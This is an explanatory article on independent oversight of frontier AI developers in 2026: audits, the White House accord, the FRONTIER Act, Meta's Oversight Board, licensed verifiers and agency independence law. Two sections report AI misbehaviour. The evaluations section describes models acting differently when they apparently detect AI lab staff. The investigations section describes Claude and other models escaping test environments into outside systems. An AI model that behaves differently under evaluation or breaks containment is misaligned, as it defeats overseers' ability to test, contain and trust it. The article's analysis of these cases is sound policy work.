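# Independent oversight bodies for AI: authority, independence and legal protection

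## What independent AI oversight is and where it stood in late 2026

Independent AI oversight is the checking of AI companies by people who do not work for them. A developer, meaning a company that trains AI models, usually knows more than anyone else about what its model can do, how the company tested it and what went wrong during development. The developer also has a financial stake in the answers. Oversight allows people outside the company to test the model, read the records, question the staff and judge whether the safety practices are sound. Anyone outside the company who does this is a verifier. An oversight body is an organisation with a standing duty to do it, and can be a board set up by the developer, a private firm or a public agency.

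The debate mostly concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. In late 2026, outside checks on them in the United States still depended largely on their consent. Six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would make outside checks a legal duty, had not got past committee.

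### Who checks a frontier developer

Frontier AI developers mostly rely on their own staff to test new models for dangerous abilities, usually under a safety framework, the developer's written rules for finding and reducing severe risks. Outsiders rarely see as much as these teams do. But the teams answer to executives who also want to ship the product, which is the standard argument for outside assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than internal review alone. It also warns that tests which reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure are still very hard to build, a problem that outside assessors face too.

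Outside evaluators are a loose group of nonprofits, academics and commercial firms. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because it can't audit work in which it has no expert. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to confirm whether a promised slowdown in AI development was real. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish.

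Governments have their own institutes. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a statute, a later administration could reshape or close the centre fairly easily. The same month President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) contrasts this with the mandate in President Biden's earlier order, which Trump had revoked on his first day back in office. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models largely by agreement with the companies.

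Auditors that developers are legally required to hire are the rarest type of independent overseer, though state legislatures have acted on frontier safety ahead of Congress. Illinois passed a bill shortly before the Future of Privacy Forum published *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

### Evaluations, audits and investigations

People often use "audit" to mean any outside check. This does some harm because testing a model, auditing a company and investigating an incident require different evidence and skills, and a body built for one of these jobs can be nearly useless at another.

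Evaluators give a model tasks and measure what it does. In August 2026, for example, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks fixed and varied who the model was apparently talking to. According to Krywko, frontier models behaved differently depending on the person's identity. The effects were small on average, but when the person was supposedly an AI lab employee, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this is no longer visible in newer models. An evaluation may therefore accurately measure how a model behaves with evaluators but not how it behaves with other people.

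An audit checks a company's conduct or claims against stated criteria and ends in a signed report. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two checks with different criteria. In the yearly compliance audit, a third party checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. For the largest companies, the bill therefore adds an assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private verifier licensed by the government. The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are adequate, which under the bill means that they must ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

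An investigation begins after something has gone wrong, and the investigator works backwards through logs and interviews to find out how it happened. There were plenty of incidents to investigate in 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, along with disclosures from Meta and OpenAI of models reaching beyond their test environments. In the Anthropic cases, the models had reached the internet from the environments in which the company was evaluating them. An audit of how the company contains its tests might have revealed that weakness, but a score on a test of dangerous abilities would not have.

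### Independence and authority

Independence is freedom from control, payment pressure and personal interest that could bias a verifier's findings. Authority is what the verifier may legally do. A verifier can easily have one without the other, though proposals for "strong" oversight tend to treat them as the same thing.

Transluce, a nonprofit, is independent but has no authority over developers. It could publish an awkward finding about frontier models, but its report did not oblige any developer to reply or change anything.

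The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives would give an official authority without independence. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules for safety frameworks, license the IVOs and revoke their licences. The Secretary of Commerce, who serves at the president's pleasure, would appoint the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could therefore have considerable power over developers and still find it hard to act against the wishes of the White House. Developers also have ways of being heard there. People who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee allied with the president, in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million. The donations prove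 nothing about any particular decision, but they show why independence from the industry is hard to secure without some independence from politicians as well.

Personal interest is the hardest of the three threats to write a rule against. Chiodo worries that under Amodei's plan, evaluators with a desk and a badge will go to the Friday drinks, make friends and find it harder to criticize. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An overseer is captured when it comes to serve those it oversees. Closeness wears down a verifier's independence, but it also lets the verifier find things out.

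Authority comes in degrees. Five steps are enough to place most bodies:

1. See. The body may examine the model and the records and talk to the staff, and the developer has to let it.
2. Publish. The body may tell the public what it found without asking the developer's permission.
3. Demand an answer. The developer must respond to a finding by a deadline, either with a plan or with reasons for doing nothing.
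4. Require a fix. The developer must correct the problem, and faces a penalty if it refuses.
5. Stop a model. The body may halt the training, release or internal use of a model until the danger has passed.

Mistakes do more harm further down the list. A developer can rebut a wrong report in an afternoon, but a wrong order to withdraw a model could cost it months of revenue, so one would expect the later steps to come with more procedure and a right of appeal. Different bodies can also take different steps. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, an IVO would have access to a developer's unredacted records at any time, but only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. Amodei's proposal covers only seeing and publishing, and Anthropic would keep a right to redact some material.

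### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's new official term for AI. Mascellino names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They signed under some public pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month, cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

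The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its designers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
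2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and from the outside auditor, and sees to it that the company deals with them.

This pattern resembles corporate finance, where a listed company has financial controls, an internal audit department, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. In finance, though, the law defines "auditor" and "independent", and in the United States a dedicated regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the audit firms. The accord has no such legal definitions or regulator behind it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what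 independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and a firm could even help to design a developer's controls and then assess them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she stands to gain from stricter definitions, but the accord does lack them.

Measured by the five steps, the accord gives outsiders very little. Only one of its four layers, the external auditor, is outside the company. The auditor needs some access to assess the controls, but each developer apparently decides how much. Mascellino describes the auditor as reporting to the board committee and doesn't mention publication. The committee, made up of the developer's own directors, is responsible for requiring fixes, and no outsider can stop a model.

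The accord also does not legally bind the companies, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as industry self-regulation presented as something more formal, with a vague reference to possible future laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings could eventually produce a definition of an auditor, but the companies being audited would be writing it. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but The Straits Times reported no names for it.

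### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would impose legal duties where the accord relies on promises. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it develops one part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sorts the bigger companies by revenue and AI spending. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $50 million over the preceding 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the same period. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion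 and $10 billion, or averages of about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion a year. Large developers would need the annual compliance audit, and very large ones would also need an IVO. By late November 2026, the bill had not reached a floor vote.

The bill's prospects had looked better earlier in the year. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that Congress needed an AI framework before the end of the year and that a recent bipartisan House proposal could be a good starting point, MLex reported. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan pressed the committee again on 1 September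 (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). Two weeks later, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote was expected soon. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) says that the committee chair declared in September that the bill would no longer advance, though other coverage does not clearly confirm this.

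The sponsors kept working on the bill anyway, and on 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. According to Faisal, the new outline puts a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary in charge of an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. An assistant secretary ranks below an under secretary, but the Senate would have a say in the appointment, which the July text left to the Secretary of Commerce. Faisal also gives the threshold for outside evaluation as $5 billion in annual revenue, whereas the July text counted revenue over three years; the full text should show which measure applies. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress convenes in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Faisal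 expects Frank Pallone to take over the committee from Guthrie.

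## Choosing what kind of body to create

An oversight body can take one of three basic forms. A company can create a board and agree by contract to obey it. A government can license private verifiers, and either require developers to hire one or reward those that do. Or a legislature can pass a statute setting up a public agency with its own legal powers. Whoever grants a body its power can usually withdraw it, which explains much of how each form fails.

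### Meta's Oversight Board

The best-documented company-created board is the Oversight Board, which had little to do with frontier AI when it started. Facebook, now Meta, announced it in 2018, when public trust in the company was very low, and it began work in 2020, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits 'frustrations' in oversight work* (2025). After exhausting Meta's own appeals, users can appeal to the board if Meta takes down their post or leaves up a post they reported.

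Meta puts money into a trust rather than paying the members directly. The trust works through a limited liability company that hires the staff and signs contracts with the members. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the arrangement as a non-charitable purpose trust under Delaware law, roughly a trust that exists to carry out a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. Meta cannot take back money it has put in, but it chooses the trustees, who are three to six individuals and one trust company.

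The Oversight Board's charter (2023) sets out protections for its members. Members serve up to three three-year terms, and their pay cannot depend on how they rule. The trustees may remove a member for breaching the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. Meta chose the first co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other original members. A committee of the board now finds new candidates, and the trustees formally appoint them. The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) give co-chairs less protection in their leadership role. The managers of the limited liability company, who are the Meta-appointed trustees and the co-chairs, can remove a co-chair from that post without a vote of the board.

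The board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta. The company must restore or remove the post within seven days, unless doing so would break the law, and must look into doing the same with identical posts in a similar context. The board's broader recommendations, such as changing a rule or fixing a system, are advisory. Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days but may refuse them.

Of the five steps from seeing to stopping, the board can publish, demand an answer and require fixes to individual posts. Its weak point is access to information. Meta must supply a basic file on each case, but it can refuse further requests if it judges the information unnecessary, or on grounds such as legal privilege and privacy. Meta can't cut the board's formal powers on its own, but its veto over charter changes lets it stop anyone else from extending them.

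### The board's record

The board's binding decisions cover very few of the disputes that reach it. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). In 31 of the 65, Meta admitted its mistake once the board picked the case. The board tries to choose cases that can guide later ones, so its wider effect depends mostly on its recommendations, which Meta is free to ignore.

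By the board's count, Meta had carried out, made progress on or already been doing 74% of the 317 recommendations issued since 2021. As of August 2025, published information demonstrated full implementation of 60 recommendations and partial implementation of 47. Together these are about a third of the total, which is the safer figure for changes that an outsider can confirm. Meta had reported progress on another 89. It said the work was done on a further 47, but the board had no other evidence of this. Meta had declined, omitted or reframed 72. (The categories add up to 315, so two recommendations are missing from the breakdown.) Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the board, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that Meta adopted roughly 75% in whole or in part. They seem to be using the board's broader count.

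Some of those changes affected many people. On the board's advice, Meta began letting users who broke certain rules for the first time complete a short lesson instead of taking a strike on their account. Over three months in early 2025, more than 7.1 million Facebook users and 730,000 Instagram users opened the notice offering the lesson. Nearly 3 million started it, and over 80% of those on each platform finished. An advisory body that is guaranteed a public reply and has staff to track what happens next can evidently change what a company does.

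Meta's Oversight Board can do little when the company's leadership changes policy. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States. The decision didn't concern a particular post, so the board could only comment, and in April it called the decision hasty. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Dawn that content moderation on Meta's platforms had "rather gotten worse" since the board's creation, and that effective oversight would need to be much bigger and faster, with power over how the platforms work.

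### The dispute over Meta's money

Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust in 2019, intending the money to last six years. It added $150 million in 2022, as the Board announced, and $30 million in 2024 to cover operations through 2027. Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that a later contribution extended the funding to 2028, and presented the money as a renewed commitment.

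Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* gives a bleaker account, based on unnamed sources. It reports that Meta cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might stop funding the board after that. Staff were expecting more layoffs, and Meta had been sending the board fewer cases and policy questions. Meta and the board were still negotiating.

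A founding member of the board, writing in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, calls its dependence on a single funder a vulnerability but says it has not compromised the board's independence. The member would prefer a fund that the whole industry pays into. Platformer's reporting doesn't contradict the claim of independence, because it concerns the board's survival rather than any softened ruling. The trust protects members if Meta wants to punish them for a recent decision, but not if Meta loses interest in the board, because Meta decides on each new contribution and, under the bylaws, reviews the board's effectiveness when it does so.

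The board has been looking beyond Meta. In July 2026 it said that leading AI models might be restricting free expression. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, describes this as an attempt to extend the board's influence. On 1 October the board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Platformer reports that one option in the talks with Meta is for the trust to create a new entity that would do similar work for other technology platforms. Members who advise AI companies to set up boards like theirs are therefore also describing a service that their own institution may soon need to sell.

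Yoshino and Lemos's advice is still worth considering. They recommend that any such body have irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, published reasons, and a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response to both. The Oversight Board already has most of these features, but its future is in doubt. A developer copying the model would need to add a rule for renewal, such as a funding formula that the developer cannot change alone.

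Moving the model to AI raises a harder problem. A wrong ruling on one post costs Meta almost nothing, which is probably part of why Meta could agree to be bound. A frontier developer releases a handful of major models a year, and a binding ruling against one of them could cost it an enormous amount, so it is much less clear that a developer would sign that contract, or honour it under pressure. Appeals also come after the harm has happened. The founding member writing in Just Security considers a body that only responds to cases too slow for AI, and wants an oversight body to have the mandate and money to look for risks in advance.

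### Google's AI ethics council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who were to meet four times that year to discuss questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google had chosen all eight and would not have to follow their advice. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

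Meta took about two years to open its board after announcing it, and spent much of that time on the documents that Google's council lacked. Google's council had no charter, so there was no agreed procedure for choosing members or settling a dispute about one. It also had no trust, which meant Google could close it by updating a blog post. Google shut the council as quickly as it had set it up, so it got little benefit from the speed that is supposed to be an advantage of company-created boards. A company can sign up experts in weeks and pay them what it likes.

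Both cases suggest that a company-created board usually fails because the company abandons it. The company finds the board embarrassing or too expensive, or changes its priorities, and nobody outside the company has the standing to insist that the board continue.

### Why Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee are not outside verifiers

Two frontier developers each have a safety body with real legal power. Both bodies are part of their company's own governance, though they look independent at first.

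Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who are neither employees nor investors. The trust holds a special class of shares that have no financial value but let it elect a majority of the company's seven directors. Yoshino and Lemos report that directors it appointed now hold that majority. This gives the trust considerable but indirect power, because a board can replace a chief executive or hold back a product. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) says this requirement could lead some investors to value the shares less.

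The formal power of Anthropic's trust is to choose directors. It doesn't include testing models, auditing records or publishing findings, though Anthropic calls the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI. Yoshino and Lemos add that the trust's governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve one-year terms and that shareholders can override the trust in ways few people understand. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Outsiders can't work out how likely that is without seeing the agreement.

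In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic dropped its safety framework's pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safety mechanisms were in place. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees objected, agreed after careful thought, or had no part in the decision. A verifier with a duty to publish would have had to take a position.

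OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power than the Oversight Board. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and is chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. That is the fifth of the five steps, well beyond what the Oversight Board can do. The commitments also give the two attorneys general some control over the arrangement.

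Its members are nonetheless directors of the organisation they oversee, and they rely largely on the company's staff for information. They don't publish their decisions. The writer in Just Security points out that the committee did not prevent OpenAI from adding mental health features to its chatbot, despite calls for caution from people including former employees. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee considered and rejected those warnings or never discussed them.

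Both bodies can be useful for oversight. An external auditor needs someone inside the company who can act on an unfavorable report, and directors who can halt a release are the obvious people to receive it. The White House accord pairs an external auditor with a board committee in this way.

### Licensed private verifiers

The idea of licensing private regulators for AI goes back to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. They proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, while an industry that regulates itself is accountable to no one.

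In a regulatory market, the government and private regulators would split the job. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to deliver that outcome, and it requires AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. The private regulators compete for clients, so each has a reason to find cheaper and better methods of checking. The government monitors the results and can withdraw a licence.

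Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this approach, turned it into the independent verification organisation (IVO) that appears in the FRONTIER Act. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the model's attraction is that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are three separate entities. Philanthropists fund Fathom, which takes no corporate donations, so it has no obvious commercial stake in which model is chosen.

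Hadfield and Clark would require companies to hire a private regulator. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* departs from their proposal by letting companies choose whether to seek certification. A state could encourage them to do so by offering protection from some lawsuits, and each state could run its own licensing while recognising the others' results. A voluntary scheme is easier to pass, but the developers that most need checking can opt out. The July text of the FRONTIER Act returned to a compulsory scheme, at least for the very largest developers.

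Much of the case for private verifiers is that they can recruit more easily and adapt faster than government bodies. A private firm can pay market salaries, hire without civil service procedures and drop a test as soon as it no longer suits current models. Fathom argues that direct government regulation cannot keep pace with AI, and its proposal would require IVOs to keep revising their standards. It points to Underwriters Laboratories, which tested and certified consumer products through much of the twentieth century. Private verifiers would still compete with AI developers for the same few specialists, and a firm with one or two clients may struggle to offer a secure career.

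Competition is also the part of the proposal most open to criticism. If developers choose their verifier, a verifier can win business by being easier to satisfy as well as by doing better work. Credit rating agencies are the usual cautionary example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate the mortgage securities they issued and could switch to another agency, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Verifiers of frontier AI would have very few potential clients, so losing one could put a verifier out of business.

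Supporters reasonably reply that the government sets the standard and can revoke the licence of any verifier that weakens it. That works only if the government can tell when this happens. It can count car accidents, but with catastrophic risk, a lax verifier and a strict one may have identical records for years because the disaster that would distinguish them has not happened. The July bill makes this worse by using the criterion that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about whether a model meets it, so standards could slip without anyone acting in bad faith if developers simply hired the more optimistic one.

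How the government pays verifiers also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) used evolutionary game theory to model a regulatory market, and found that paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire. Companies learn to adjust their conduct to how hard the regulators are looking, which leaves the regulators little reason to invest in better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. That seems sensible, but somebody in government must then be able to repeat part of the verifier's work. The state therefore needs fewer experts under a licensing system, but it cannot do without them.

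The government could limit leniency by assigning verifiers to developers, though this would remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark were counting on. That looks like a good trade for frontier AI. The innovation worth having is in testing methods, and verifiers could still compete to develop better ones in order to win government contracts or more assignments.

### A public agency

A statute can give a public agency powers that no contract or licence provides, such as demanding documents from an unwilling company, fining one that lies, and ordering a model off the market. An agency also doesn't lose a client when it delivers bad news. Legitimacy is another reason to choose a public agency, because how much catastrophic risk the public should bear in return for the benefits of AI is a political question as much as a technical one. A private firm can estimate the risk, but it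 has no mandate to decide that the risk is acceptable. An agency answers to elected officials, and developers can challenge its decisions in court.

The usual objection to a government agency is that government is slow, but this is a better argument against writing technical details into statutes than against having an agency. Fathom calls the European Union's AI Act a cautionary tale, and Yoshino and Lemos argue that by the time new laws arrive, companies tend to be working on newer technology than the laws were written for. Once a law is in place, though, an agency can change its tests without another vote. It still has to follow its own procedures, and a contested rule can spend years in court.

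Hiring is difficult but manageable. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, far below what frontier developers pay experienced researchers, but Congress has let the Securities and Exchange Commission and other financial regulators pay above it. Britain's AI Security Institute began as a government taskforce in 2023, and within about a year it had recruited senior people who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. The institute has no power to regulate developers, however, so its example is better evidence about recruitment than about how fast an agency with legal powers would act.

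The more worrying objection is that an agency typically fails when the politicians above it stop wanting its job done, or want it to do a different one. A president can undo an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's. Only Congress can repeal a statute, but an administration can still cut the agency's funding or replace its leaders. A government that buys AI for its military could also be tempted to use a safety agency to go easy on cooperative suppliers and hard on the rest. In early 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reports that some commentators saw this as political retaliation.

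An oversight body can combine public and private features. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, is legally a private nonprofit, but Congress created it and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. It can set salaries outside the federal pay scale and still has the power to punish. A government can also divide tasks among several bodies, since routine testing requires technical staff who can change their methods quickly, while an order to halt a model requires public authority and a right of appeal.

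| Form | Tasks it suits | Tasks it does not suit |
|---|---|---|
| Company-created board | Hearing users' complaints about individual decisions; giving public advice on the company's rules, with a guaranteed reply | Ruling on the release of a major model; any check that has to outlast the company's goodwill |
| Licensed private verifier | Evaluating models; auditing compliance with a safety framework; judging technical precautions against a standard set by government | Deciding how much risk the public should accept; ordering a halt |
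| Public agency | Setting the standard; licensing and checking verifiers; investigating serious incidents; ordering a fix or a halt | Testing every new model itself, unless it can pay for the staff; policing a government's own use of AI without protection from political pressure |

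## Protecting members and budgets from political pressure

To keep politicians from bending a public agency, legislators usually put a board in charge of it, and they protect the board in some or all of five ways:

- Several members share each decision. A politician who wants a particular result then has to persuade or replace a majority of them.
- Members serve fixed terms that end in different years, so a new president inherits most of the board.
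- No party may hold more than a bare majority of the seats. If the majority does the White House a favour, there is probably someone on the board who will object in public.
- For-cause protection allows the president to remove a member only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct, and not for an unwelcome finding.
- The board's money comes from a source that Congress does not have to renew each year, which makes it harder to starve the board through the budget.

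Fixed terms protect a board less than they seem to unless they are very long. If terms last L years and end at regular intervals, a president who serves four years fills about 4/L of the seats, whatever the size of the board. That is 57% at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where terms last seven years, and 29% at the Federal Reserve, where governors serve fourteen. If terms are shorter than eight years, a one-term president will normally have chosen most of the board by the time he leaves. A president who can dismiss members at will doesn't have to wait for terms to end, which is why most of the lawsuits have been about for-cause protection.

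### The president's power to remove officials

The US Constitution explains how the president appoints senior officials but, apart from impeachment, not how they lose their jobs. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. It made a large exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving any of the reasons the statute allowed. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They reasoned that Congress could protect commissioners from being fired because the commission's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's. Congress went on to create dozens of agencies on that basis.

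*Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerned the board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could remove the board's members, and only for cause. The SEC's own commissioners were understood to have the same protection from the president. The Supreme Court ruled that two layers of protection were too many. It removed the board members' protection but left the board's powers intact, so the SEC can now dismiss members at will. In 2021 the SEC removed the board's chairman and invited candidates for all five seats. In 2025 the SEC's new chairman asked the board's chair to resign, and she did. Both changes came soon after the presidency changed parties.

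In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down the rule that the president could fire the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director only for cause. It objected to giving so much power to one person who was not accountable to any elected official. The same protection for members of boards like the FTC still seemed safe, though the majority was plainly unenthusiastic about it.

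In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld his power to do this by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruling what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies. Because the Constitution gives that power to the president alone, Roberts concluded, the president must be able to fire the people who use it for him.

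Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed out that the other protections also become much weaker. A president can evade a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party, and can cut any fixed term short. He could even fire commissioners until only the chair was left.

On the same day, 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 5–4 that the Federal Reserve's governors keep their for-cause protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes this as the only exception so far for high-level executive officers. The majority relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that the president did not fully control. The Research Service suggests that the Court might look for similar founding-era precedents in future cases. It is hard to imagine such a precedent for an AI regulator.

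### How the protections held in practice

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews how US counterterrorism programmes affect people's rights. It closely resembles the kind of body many people want for AI: five members chosen for their expertise, six-year terms, no more than three members from any party, and access to classified records. The Brennan Center's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* (2024) proposed it as a model for overseeing the AI that security agencies use. The board was already fragile at the time. Only its chair worked full-time, its budget was $12.3 million, and just one of its 25 staff was identifiably a technologist. Vacancies had often left it without a quorum, and only one member had ever served a full six years.

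On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, the White House personnel office emailed two of the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They did not, and Trump fired all three Democrats. That left one active member, a Republican, according to Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The board needs three members for a quorum.

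LeBlanc and Felten sued, but the statute sets terms of office without expressly forbidding the president from ending them early. A federal judge nonetheless ordered their reinstatement in May 2025, inferring protection against early removal from the board's design as a nonpartisan, expert body, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). In July, the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, put that order on hold. In mid-November 2026, almost two years after the dismissals, James (2026) still urged the court to side with the members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

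Unlike the privacy board's statute, the statute of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, expressly allows members to be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 the White House removed the NTSB's Democratic vice chairman, Alvin Brown, without publicly giving any of these reasons, and he too went to court. The NTSB still had a quorum and kept investigating. Any damage would be to how freely the remaining members feel they can write about politically awkward accidents, which outsiders can't easily observe.

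The Cyber Safety Review Board had no statute. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 so that officials and private experts could study major computer break-ins together. In 2024 it showed that it was willing to embarrass a very large government supplier, reporting that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read US officials' email and that the company's security culture was inadequate. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this one. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies, and never finished. Its members had no fixed terms or removal clause to enforce in court.

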